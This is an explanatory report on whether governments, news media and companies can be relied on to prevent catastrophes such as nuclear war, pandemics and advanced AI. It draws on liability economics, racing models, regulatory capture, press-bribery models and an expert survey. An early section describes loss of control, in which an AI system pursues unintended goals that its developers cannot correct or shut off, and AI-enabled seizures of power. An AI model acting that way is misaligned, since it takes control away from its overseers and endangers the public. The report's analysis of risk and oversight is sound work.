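# Whether governments, media and companies can be relied on as guardrails against catastrophic risk

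## What the claim is and what it would take to act as a guardrail

In public safety, a guardrail (or check) is an institution or person able to prevent or stop a dangerous act, whether their own or someone else's. A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills or ruins millions of people or more, such as a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or, in the view of many researchers, the misuse or failure of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). When people assume that somebody would notice such a threat and stop it, most have governments, the news media and companies in mind. Several writers on catastrophic risk dispute that assumption, arguing that each of these institutions mostly serves its own interest, which can conflict with protecting the public when a danger is rare, enormous and profitable to create.

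### The argument and its two versions

The argument has four steps:

1. Governments, media organizations and companies act largely on their own interest.
2. In catastrophic risks, that interest can part from protecting the public.
3. So nobody can assume that these institutions will protect the public from such risks.
4. So someone else must be able to check them.

Step 1 assumes only ordinary motives. A minister wants re-election, an editor needs readers and advertisers, a chief executive answers to shareholders, and most of the time those aims serve the public well enough. A carmaker whose brakes fail loses customers. Such harms happen often, so buyers and voters learn from them and punish whoever caused them. Step 2 concerns dangers that people can't learn about this way. If an event has never happened, there is no record to learn from, and whoever creates the danger profits every year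 that it doesn't happen. When it does happen, most of the harm falls on other people (economists call this an externality). Before then, a regulator or newspaper may not object if it has drifted towards serving the industry it should watch (scholars call this capture).

Step 1 is unfalsifiable if every act counts as self-interested, including a regulator's refusal to approve a lucrative drug. A fair test would specify the interest beforehand (votes, profit, circulation, secrecy, a career) and examine cases where that interest conflicted with public safety. The outside checker in step 4 will also have interests, so adding one helps only if its interests differ from those of the institution it checks.

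The conclusion has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version is that people should not rely on these institutions by default, and should trust them only when the evidence in a particular case supports it. The strong version is that the institutions will fail. A disaster that a government averted is a counterexample to the strong version but is compatible with the weak one, because a safeguard that works nine times in ten is not reliable enough when a million lives are at risk. If a government allowed a disaster, that supports the weak version but is far from proving the strong one.

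### The four tasks of a check

To stop a danger, someone has to detect it, disclose it to people who can act, decide to act, and have the power to stop it. Take a block of flats in which an old boiler leaks carbon monoxide, a gas with no colour or smell. Without an alarm, the tenants notice nothing until they fall ill. If one tenant has an alarm and it sounds, she has to tell the landlord and the neighbours, which she may put off if she is behind with the rent and fears eviction. The landlord then has to decide to shut the boiler down, but he would have to pay for a new one and he doesn't sleep in the building. If he refuses, someone with the power to overrule him, such as an engineer with a legal right to disconnect the gas, has to arrive before the tenants go to bed.

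A guardrail can be much less reliable than its individual parts, because a failure at any of the four tasks leaves the boiler running. If each task succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four succeed only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66).

No single institution has to do all four tasks. A newspaper can detect and disclose a danger but cannot shut off its source. A regulator may have the power to close a plant but know only what the owner reports. The company that makes a product is usually the one that knows it best, can switch it off fastest and has the most reason to keep it running. This report judges each institution discussed below by these four tasks.

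### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Much of the recent argument concerns AI, and two terms recur in it. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, whereas a chatbot only answers questions.

Researchers describe three main routes from such systems to a catastrophe. The first is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to build a weapon or attack the computers that a country depends on. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers did not intend and they cannot correct it or turn it off. The third is a seizure of power by a few people. In his 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, the computer scientist Yoshua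 Bengio worries about companies that use advanced AI to co-opt their governments, governments that use it to oppress their people, and nations that use it to dominate others.

What a guardrail has to do depends on the route to catastrophe. In cases of misuse, the developer is in a position to keep an attacker from using its tool and has some reason of its own to do so. In cases of loss of control, the developer has to stop its own product. In a seizure of power, the institution expected to act as a guardrail may be the one that has to be stopped.

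### Who makes the argument

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risk and societal collapse, put the argument bluntly in "Agents of Doom", a 2021 article for BBC Future. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Kemp worked, announced the article by tracing nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies to one source, "secretive, unchecked, power". In a later interview, excerpted in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp said the problem "is not about all of humanity" and attributed these threats to a very small number of wealthy, secretive groups: the military-industrial complex, big tech and the fossil fuel industry.

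Kemp's list matters because some of the groups on it are also expected to protect the public. Governments, for example, commission nuclear weapons. His account fits weapons better than climate change, because billions of customers burn the fuel that companies sell. Concentrating the danger in a few groups makes it harder to control in one way, because secrecy and wealth make them hard to check, and easier in another, because a dozen organizations are easier to inspect than a billion households.

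The same suspicion can apply to the people who study catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, object that an unrepresentative and powerful minority has defined what counts as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a comparably permanent loss. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's influential definition, under which a permanent failure to reach technological maturity is an existential catastrophe. This would put a billion years of sustainable and fair human life without major technical progress in the same class as extinction through nuclear war, which Cremer and Kemp doubt most people would accept. They also note that few donors fund the field. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation established by the billionaires Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI.

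Cremer and Kemp's remedy is democratic control of risk policy through deliberation by a wider public, for example in citizens' assemblies. This mostly addresses who decides and does little for detection, which in AI takes technical skill and access to the systems. They grant that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they worry about relying on one such view alone, particularly when a warning of extinction can be used to justify dangerous emergency measures. A guardrail with enough power to stop a catastrophe could therefore also do serious harm.

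Bengio separates the technical problem of controlling AI from the political problem of coordination. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system smarter than people behaves as its developers intend. If humanity could act as one mind, he argues, it would not strictly need to solve this control problem, because everyone could agree to avoid the dangerous experiments. But countries and corporations each have their own objectives, and their competing self-interests drive a race towards more capable AI without the institutions to contain the worst risks.

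Bengio argues that a company might build unsafe AI even at the risk of its own ruin, because safety and profit do not always coincide. He cites fossil fuel companies and the climate, and thalidomide, the drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960. He adds that when the size of a future risk is very uncertain, developers can easily persuade themselves that they will find a solution in time. Laws are meant to correct such conflicts of interest, but companies' legal teams look for gaps in them. Bengio still thinks that investment in safety research, regulation and treaties could bring the risks under control, which assumes that governments can be persuaded to act.

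### The expectation that humanity will rally

The opposite expectation is that people come together once a danger is grave enough. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, expressed this view in an interview that PPC Land's *Google CEO addresses AI doom scenarios with self modulating safety theory* (2025) dates to June 5, 2025. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, Fridman puts the chance that AI destroys human civilization at about 10% and asks for Pichai's own figure. Pichai doesn't give one, but he calls the underlying risk "actually pretty high". He reasons that if it really is high, all of humanity will at some point align to prevent the outcome and so make more progress against it, an effect he calls "self-modulating". Fridman agrees that people cooperate as a threat becomes "more concrete and real".

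This expectation has some basis. Leaders and shareholders would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so they share at least some of the public's interest in preventing one. Bengio also reports early signs of common purpose, such as the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, which brought together about thirty countries. But the expectation holds only if the danger becomes concrete while there is still time to stop it, and if people agree on what they are seeing. Pichai concedes in the same answer that organizing all of humanity is very hard. Even if people fully agreed and decided to act, someone would still need the means to halt a developer or a state that carried on.

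Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for halting the race to superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, report in its online supplement that policymakers in Washington often believe the AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry often say that regulation will fix the problem (*Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, 2025). This is the impression of two advocates from their own meetings, and they offer no survey to support it. Still, the mechanism is plausible, and it counts against Pichai's reasoning, because each group has a reason to do less if it is confident that the other will rally.

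### What 272 AI experts expect

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, including governance failure. They defined governance failure as regulation and oversight that fail to keep pace with AI development and so cannot manage its risks. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read the group's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, and 155 claimed expertise in governance failure.

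For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or a global collapse of democracy. The main scenario was business as usual, in which governments and organizations keep their existing practices and add no new measures against AI risks. Saeri and colleagues report a 14–17% chance of catastrophe across two of the risks, governance failure and competitive dynamics (the race among developers or states). The figure for competitive dynamics was 16.6%, which implies about 14% for governance failure.

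When the experts assumed that governments and organizations would take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, their estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, though none of the 24 risks fell below 5%. This fits the weak version of the argument better than the strong one.

The experts gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies, and judged users and the affected public the most vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues conclude that developers and governance bodies risk "weakening together rather than compensating for one another", because a race penalizes cautious developers and tempts developers to press governments for weaker rules. This conclusion is their own interpretation, which the experts did not rate.

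Respondents' written comments differed widely. One put the chance of catastrophe from governance failure at 40%. Another observed that when governance fails, the governing bodies are probably not hurt themselves: "they just failed in their jobs". A third noted that the recklessness of rival companies endangers AI companies' own employees, so a shared interest in survival does not by itself end a race. A more optimistic respondent thought the industry could slow the race quite easily, because every developer fears an AI equivalent of the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the public backlash that would follow.

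Saeri and colleagues describe all these figures as summaries of expert belief and do not claim that they match real-world frequencies. They also warn that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their peers. Earlier forecasting research found that subject specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Few participants worked inside the institutions in question, with 12 reporting a government employer and 9 a frontier AI company. The $100 billion threshold also allows a purely financial loss to count as a catastrophe.

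## Theory: why an institution's interest can part from public safety

Economic theory offers several reasons why a company, a government or a newspaper may do too little about a rare disaster, even if the people in it are competent and decent. Most concern who bears the losses when something goes wrong. Companies are the simplest case, because the law is already meant to make them pay for the harm they cause.

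### Companies and the limits of liability

A factory that dumps solvent in a river creates an externality, because it saves the cost of proper disposal while the town downstream pays for the clean-up. Left alone, the factory will dump too much, because it doesn't pay for the damage. Liability law is one remedy. If the town can sue for the full damage, the factory's owners have a financial reason to avoid causing it.

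But a factory can pay for harm only up to the value of its assets. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) showed that parties that cannot pay in full, which lawyers call judgment-proof, take on too many risky activities and are too careless in carrying them out. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount in an accident that does $100,000 of damage as in one that does $30,000, and so has no financial reason to treat the larger accident as worse. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage and then spend too little on its safety.

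Let *x* be the cost of a firm's precautions, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm an accident does. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*. At that level, the last dollar of care prevents one dollar of expected harm. A firm whose assets *y* are smaller than *h* loses only *y* in an accident. If it cares only about its average return, it minimizes *x + p(x)y* and so spends less on precautions. With few enough assets, it spends nothing on them.

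Suppose a firm that shareholders value at $50 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of doing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The firm can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is $50 million a year, and its incentive for care is 200 times too weak. A safety measure that cost $1 billion a year and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm a year but save the firm only $25 million. The factor of 200 is the harm divided by the firm's value, so a better estimate of the probability would not change it. Concern for the firm's reputation would not change it either, because the $50 billion already includes the value of its good name and future profits.

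A firm's incentive to take precautions also depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under a negligence rule it pays only if it took less than due care, meaning the precautions that a court considers reasonable. Shavell shows that the negligence rule gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive, because taking due care frees it from liability. In the example above, a measure that cost $40 million and halved the risk would save the firm only $25 million under strict liability. Under a negligence rule, if a court accepted the measure as due care, the firm would save the full $50 million, which is more than the measure costs. If due care cost $1 billion, though, the firm would do better to risk the lawsuit. A court also has to know what due care is, which is hard for a technology that has never caused a disaster.

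Such a firm has little reason to insure itself fully. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses he would otherwise never have to pay. Compulsory insurance would help up to the limit of the policy. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) proposes a minimum of about $2 billion for frontier AI developers, but that is only one five-thousandth of the harm in the example. Shavell finds a drawback in each of the other remedies he considers. Prison can deter people who have little money to lose, but it is costly to society. Safety regulation works only if the regulator knows what to require. Even then, a firm that obeys the rules has too strong a reason to enter a dangerous business, because it doesn't pay for the harm that remains.

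### Racing against rivals

Competition can weaken the incentive further. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two players racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. In the model, the winner takes nearly everything, and a disaster ruins both players no matter who caused it.

Suppose, in a simplified version of the model, that the prize is worth 100, the chance of ruin is 20%, and ruin means a loss of 1,000 for each developer. A developer that deploys first expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120. A developer that lets its rival go first wins nothing and faces the same danger, so it expects −200. Going first is better by 80. It would still be better by 80 if the loss from ruin were a million, because both developers face the same expected loss from ruin whoever goes first. But if neither deployed,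 both would be at zero. Tan calls the conditions in which developers deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region", and finds that this region grows as the loss from ruin increases.

The cancellation depends on the rival going ahead anyway. If the rival would also hold back, a developer chooses between −120 and zero, and self-interest favours waiting. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable once the loss from a failure exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their model describes players deciding whether to start a race, while his describes a race already under way. A developer's choice therefore depends heavily on what it believes about the others and whether it can verify that they have stopped. The cancellation also requires the danger to be the same whoever deploys. A developer that thought its own entry made disaster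 more likely would have to include that added risk in its calculation.

As remedies, Tan proposes making developers liable and sharing the prize. In his two-player model, liability eliminates the suicide region only when it reaches twice the cost of ruin, which no company could pay. He accepts that nobody could enforce liability after an existential disaster, but argues that the threat would still deter developers beforehand because the same kind of failure could cause a smaller disaster.

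Even without a race, the least worried developer may determine how soon a risky system is released. Shulman and Thornley call this a winner's curse in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* If ten developers each estimate a system's danger with some error, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release it. So one developer's underestimate may be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if the average developer judges the danger correctly.

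### Governments and concentrated interests

A government can make rules for companies whose incentives to be safe are too weak. But the people who write those rules answer to voters, donors and ministries, and some groups can put more pressure on them than others. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups often fail to act on a shared interest because each member benefits from the others' efforts even without helping. Small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 300 million people. The public would gain $3 billion and the companies would lose $1 billion. Each company could still sensibly spend millions to block the rule, while few citizens would give up an evening to campaign for a $10 benefit.

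Governments have nonetheless adopted policies that Olson's theory makes unlikely. Wiener (2005), in a review of the books *Catastrophe* and *Collapse*, names two: the US Clean Air Act and the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out ozone-damaging gases. He observes that either Olson's prediction is wrong or these apparently public-spirited policies actually served special interests. The two cases show at least that diffuse interests sometimes win.

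George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, took the argument further in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries obtain regulation from politicians, offering votes and money in return for subsidies, favourable prices or barriers against new competitors. This is the best-known theory of regulatory capture. Engstrom (2013), in *Corralling Capture*, considers the idea of capture central to debates about federal agencies but often misused. Capture can produce strict rules as well as lax ones, because strict rules can keep out smaller rivals. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, suggests that the largest AI companies call for regulation at least partly because they hope it will consolidate their position.

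Short terms of office cause a separate problem, which would exist even without industry lobbying. If a disaster has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening in any year, a minister who ignores it for four years has a 99.6% chance of leaving office before it happens. A minister who prepares for it has to raise taxes or cancel other projects now, and if the preparation works, voters see nothing happen. They could reward her, but only if they knew about the danger and believed she had reduced it.

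Governments also have their own stake in some dangerous technologies, as customers, promoters or military users. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), nuclear power promised the United States profits and a lasting strategic advantage, but neither the federal government nor private insurers would accept unlimited liability for an accident. In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress capped the industry's liability and arranged a fund to compensate victims. The cap helped get reactors built but weakened the deterrent effect of liability.

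*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) examines experiments in which government agencies themselves could cause catastrophic and irreversible harm. It calls for legal restrictions beforehand because damages paid afterwards are inadequate for such harm. An agency that wants the results of an experiment is badly placed to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

States also compete with one another. Just Security reports that most worry more about overregulating AI than underregulating it, because strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. The article treats the European Union, and at times China, as exceptions.

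### How to tell whether an industry has captured its regulator

After a disaster, critics often allege regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, cite such claims about the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010. They think capture is real and dangerous, but complain that many writers treat a plausible story as proof of it.

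In 1892, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, wrote a letter advising a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal body that regulated railroads. Olney argued that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while its supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that it would come to take the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence of capture. But it contains only a prediction, by a man with a stake in the matter, that the commission's later decisions alone could confirm.

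The criticisms that Carpenter and Moss make of earlier research amount to three tests for a claim of capture:

- **Public interest:** The critic should say what the public interest required, in terms specific enough for evidence to contradict.
- **Shift in policy:** The critic should show that the regulator's actual decisions moved away from that standard and towards what the industry wanted. Olney's letter fails this test.
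- **Cause:** The critic should show that the industry worked for the shift and plausibly brought it about, and should rule out other explanations.

Much of the older research on regulatory capture doesn't establish cause. In 1987 the economists Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that workplace-safety and environmental rules weighed more heavily on small firms and on industries in the American South. They concluded that regulation had become a "predatory device" for enriching some firms at their rivals' expense. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noted that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to cotton-dust limits once they had complied, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule can also last because of inertia, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public likes it. In a later chapter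 of the same book, *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, they describe how several generations of researchers relied on such correlations and how hard it is to demonstrate capture.

A partly captured regulator can still do useful work. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's conclusion, Moss and Carpenter stress that capture varies in degree and kind across agencies. The introduction credits regulation with safer food, safer bank deposits and cleaner air. Both points count against a general claim that regulators serve industry. They are less reassuring about catastrophic risk, because short terms of office and a state's own interest in a technology can produce bad decisions without any capture.

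### Why news about remote dangers is undersupplied

Voters cannot punish a government for neglecting a danger they have never heard of. Much of what they know comes from journalists, who have to fund their work by selling it. News about a danger is hard to sell to everyone who benefits from it, because people who don't buy it are protected too, and rival outlets can repeat the findings within the hour. Suppose a newspaper spends $500,000 investigating a chemical plant, and the repairs that follow are worth $10 to each of a million neighbours. The investigation creates $10 million of value, but if it attracts a thousand new subscribers at $100 a year, the paper earns $100,000 in the first year.

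Newspapers have even less incentive to investigate a danger when it is remote. There are no victims to interview, and checking the technical claims may take months and require specialists whom few newsrooms employ. Many of the people who would benefit from a warning live abroad or are not yet born. If the warning works and nothing happens, readers may think the newspaper was alarmist.

Yet fear can sell newspapers. Wiener cites research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others showing that people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare, dreaded ones, so a vivid story about killer robots may find plenty of readers. Newspapers are less likely to produce the expensive reporting that establishes whether a danger is real, who is creating it and what they know.

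Commercial and political pressure can also bias what is reported, which is one form of media capture. An owner with other businesses has a reason to protect them, and a large advertiser can withdraw its money. Reporters who cover a weapons programme or an AI company need sources inside it, and they may lose that access if they publish a hostile article. Money for investigations would reduce the undersupply but do little about these pressures if it came from the same owners or advertisers. Independent competitors help more, because anyone who wants to suppress a story has to silence every outlet that could publish it.

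### What is different about catastrophes

Most of these problems also exist for ordinary dangers, which societies often learn to manage. Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, contrasts two kinds of tragedy. In the "tragedy of the commons", many people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery. Catches fall, prices rise, and people can respond with quotas or taxes before the fish are gone. In what Wiener calls the "tragedy of the uncommons", a rare event may destroy everything without any earlier sign. His examples, taken from Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe*, include an engineered pathogen and an asteroid collision.

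Wiener later developed the idea in a public lecture, summarized in CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. People find it hard to imagine an event they have never seen, and their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims, an effect known as mass numbing. The law also deters too little, because the disaster may destroy the institutions that would punish those responsible. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that nobody could sue after human extinction, and that even a lesser collapse might leave no working courts.

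One possible answer, published by the legal research institute LawAI, is for courts to award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could easily have become a catastrophe, while the company still exists and can pay. The company would then face some of the penalty that nobody could collect after a catastrophe. This works only if such near misses happen, someone outside the company learns of them, and a court can judge how much worse they could have been. It does nothing about a danger whose first accident is a catastrophe.

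A government that counts only its own citizens will ignore most of the deaths in a global disaster, just as a polluting factory ignores the town downstream. A large country may still have a strong reason to act, but when a small country pays for prevention, most of the benefit goes to foreigners.

Even a government acting purely in the public interest would have to ignore some warnings of catastrophe, so neglect is not always evidence of self-interest. Wiener points out that the number of imaginable catastrophes grows without limit as their probability approaches zero, and that measures against one can cause another. For instance, an attempt to deflect an asteroid might break it into many pieces that are more likely to hit the Earth.

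### Whether prevention already pays

Shulman and Thornley argue that preventing catastrophes is already in a nation's interest. They use the standard cost-benefit analysis that US agencies apply to road safety and pollution, counting only American lives. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the combined risk from AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war at 17% or more over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade. This gives an average American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

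They then consider a package of measures that includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, nuclear safeguards and AI safety research. Shulman and Thornley estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation runs as follows:

1. If 5 billion of at most 9 billion people die, each American's chance of being among them is at least 5/9. Reducing the risk by 0.1 points therefore reduces each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
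2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. The US Department of Transportation values a life saved at between about $7 million and $16.5 million, based on what people pay to avoid small risks. At the lowest value, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years, as if every benefit came at the end of the decade, leaves $646 billion, well above the $400 billion cost.

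About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, so the result doesn't depend on concern for future generations. Under the assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic (a reduction of 0.5 points, $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate), the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining many worlds like this one and judging that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them, a reduction of 0.1 percentage points. With their cautious values, the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so a sceptic who expected half the reduction they claim would reject it. The case for the pandemic measures is firmer. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly risk of a similar pandemic by 0.2 points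 would justify spending $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost less than that.

If this calculation is roughly right, the American national interest favours far more prevention than the government pays for. The conflict is then between the nation's interest and that of its leaders, who bear the cost within their term and may get no credit for the benefit. This is more hopeful than a conflict between the national interest and public safety, because informed voters could change their leaders' incentives. But the argument is strongest for a large country. The same reduction would be worth about $10 billion to a country of 5 million people, so it would gain more by waiting for others to pay. Shulman and Thornley make a similar point about a measure costing $1 trillion, which by their cautious figures is too expensive for the United States alone but worth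 buying for a group of nations.

### Whether leaders' own survival restrains them

Executives and officials would themselves die in an extinction, a loss that no bankruptcy law can limit. How much this restrains them depends partly on how large they think the risk is. The Department of Transportation values preventing an average American's death at $11.8 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1-in-1,000 risk of one's own death is worth $11,800, less than half a day's pay for an executive who earns $10 million a year. Rich people would pay more to stay alive, and many leaders also care about their children and strangers. But even 100 times $11,800, about $1.2 million, is small compared with the fortune a founder can make from a successful company. If the founder believed the risk was 1 in 10, fear for his own life would weigh far more heavily.

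A leader who believes in the danger has a safety reason to stop only if they also believe that stopping would reduce it. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement, quoted by Tan, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Their companies went on building more capable systems. This behaviour fits Tan's model, in which someone who expects a rival to carry on gains no safety by stopping. It also fits a sincere belief that their own company would be more careful than the others, or that the benefits justify the risk.

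Fear of shared destruction can work better in nuclear deterrence. A leader who launches a nuclear attack can expect retaliation, while one who holds back probably avoids the war altogether, so the prospect of ruin does not cancel out as it does in Tan's race. Even so, Shulman and Thornley point to many close calls, including the Cuban Missile Crisis, and note that leaders often have selfish reasons for brinkmanship. Fear for one's own life is also weakest as a restraint when a disaster would fall well short of extinction. For example, a pandemic that killed ten million people would leave nearly all the world's ministers and chief executives alive.

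## Theory: how institutions check one another, and how AI could weaken this

The theories so far explain why an institution left to itself may do too little about a catastrophe. The best theoretical reply is that institutions are rarely left to themselves, and that selfish institutions could still protect people if enough of their interests oppose one another. A newspaper that wants readers gains by exposing a minister who ignored a warning, and an opposition party that wants his job gains by repeating the story, even if neither cares about the public.

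### Madison on ambition

The classic statement of this idea is James Madison's *The Federalist 51*, published in February 1788 as part of a series in New York newspapers defending the proposed US Constitution. Madison assumes that officials want power, and writes that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He argues that each branch of government should have the legal means to resist the others, and that its members should have personal motives for doing so. A senator who enjoys the Senate's powers will then defend them against a president, whether or not the senator cares about liberty.

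The branches of government can check one another only if they are independent. Madison argues that the members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and should not control their pay. If the legislature could cut judges' salaries, he writes, the judges' independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal". He relaxes the rule on appointments for judges, because they need unusual qualifications and a permanent post soon removes any feeling of dependence on whoever appointed them. A safety inspector whom a company chooses, pays and can dismiss meets none of these conditions.

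Madison worried about one branch taking another's powers, and about a majority oppressing a minority. In both cases, the losing side has a reason to resist. A dangerous technology may have no such opponent inside the government. If a president wants a new weapon and legislators want the factories in their districts, both gain from building it.

Rivalry also works better against reckless acts than against neglect. Every body that can block government action provides another chance to stop a dangerous act, but it can also block a new law needed to address a danger created by a company. Madison raised a related concern that an executive with an absolute veto over laws might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones.

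### The price of burying a story

The economists Besley and Prat (2006), in *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?*, built a mathematical model of how rivalry protects the press. Several identical news outlets hold proof that the government is dishonest or incompetent, and the government can pay them to keep quiet. Let *n* be the number of outlets and *a* the revenue that an outlet would earn if it alone published the story. Let *τ* (tau) be what the government must spend to deliver one dollar of benefit to an outlet. It is high if bribery is risky and low if favours are easy to arrange. The government has to spend *τa* on each outlet, so silence costs *nτa* in total. If re-election is worth *r* to the government, it buys silence when

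*nτa < r*.

Suppose an outlet would earn $10 million by publishing the story alone, the government spends $2 to deliver each dollar of benefit, and re-election is worth $100 million to the government.

| Independent outlets | Cost of silencing each | Total cost | Does the government buy silence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20 million | $20 million | Yes |
| 3 | $20 million | $60 million | Yes |
| 10 | $20 million | $200 million | No |

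To silence ten outlets, the government must pay each of them as much as it would pay a single outlet. One report is enough to inform the voters, so the government pays only if it can silence everyone. Each outlet therefore knows that the other nine will stay quiet, and that it could earn the whole $10 million by publishing. A benefit of $1 million, which is what each outlet would earn if all ten published and split the audience, is too small to keep it quiet.

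Common ownership removes this protection because outlets with the same owner don't compete for the story. If one company bought all ten outlets, it would still earn only $10 million by publishing, and the government could silence all ten for $20 million. An owner with other businesses may be even cheaper to silence. Besley and Prat give the example of the carmaker FIAT, which until 2003 controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers and could benefit from limits on Asian car imports or subsidies for new cars. If such a favour cost the government 40 cents for each dollar it was worth to the owner, silencing even ten separate owners would cost only $40 million.

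A government can also reward outlets for staying silent by giving them access to its leaders. An exclusive interview is worth less to an outlet when many others get one too, so silence is again harder to secure when there are more outlets.

Some evidence fits the model. Vladimiro Montesinos, the intelligence chief of Peru under President Alberto Fujimori, kept detailed records of the bribes he paid. Besley and Prat cite John McMillan and Pablo Zoido, who found that Montesinos paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians, and inferred that the media were the strongest check on the government. Besley and Prat also compared 88 countries. Presidents and prime ministers had been in office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned a large share of the newspaper market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. Where ownership was concentrated in a few hands, the average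 was 10.8 years, against 5.3 elsewhere. Besley and Prat call this evidence crude and do not claim that ownership caused the difference. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who stays long enough can take over the newspapers.

The model is less reassuring about catastrophic risk, for two reasons. First, a technical story about a remote danger may attract few readers, which makes *a* small. If the story would earn an outlet $100,000, the government in the example could silence all ten outlets for $2 million. Second, the government has to pay only the outlets that have the evidence. In a version of the model where outlets choose how much to spend on reporting, the government bribes only the best-informed ones. If only two of the ten employ anyone who can understand the danger, only those two protect the public.

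Besley and Prat also assume that outlets print only what they can verify, but a warning about an unprecedented disaster may depend on expert judgement. More outlets do not always mean better news. Besley and Prat cite models in which competition increases bias, because readers like to have their beliefs confirmed or because reporters have strong ideological views.

### Why several checks can fail together

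Madison's argument and Besley and Prat's both rely on institutions being independent of one another, and a simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose three institutions can each detect a danger, disclose it, decide to act and stop it, so that a catastrophe happens only if all three fail, and each fails 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases.

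Now suppose that 30% of each institution's failures come from a single cause that disables all three, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Such a failure happens in 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of cases. Each institution also fails for its own reasons about 14% of the time, but all three do so at once in only about 0.3% of cases. In total, all three fail together in about 6.3% of cases, nearly eight times the rate if their failures were independent.

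Adding more institutions of the same kind would hardly help. Ten independent checks would all fail about once in 10 million cases, but ten that shared this cause would still all fail 6% of the time. With three checks, halving each one's failure rate would reduce the chance that all three fail to about 3%. Keeping the failure rates the same but cutting the proportion of failures that come from the shared cause from 30% to 10% would reduce it to about 2.6%. These percentages are only illustrative, but they show why a government that wanted better protection might gain as much from making its existing checks more independent of one another as from strengthening them.

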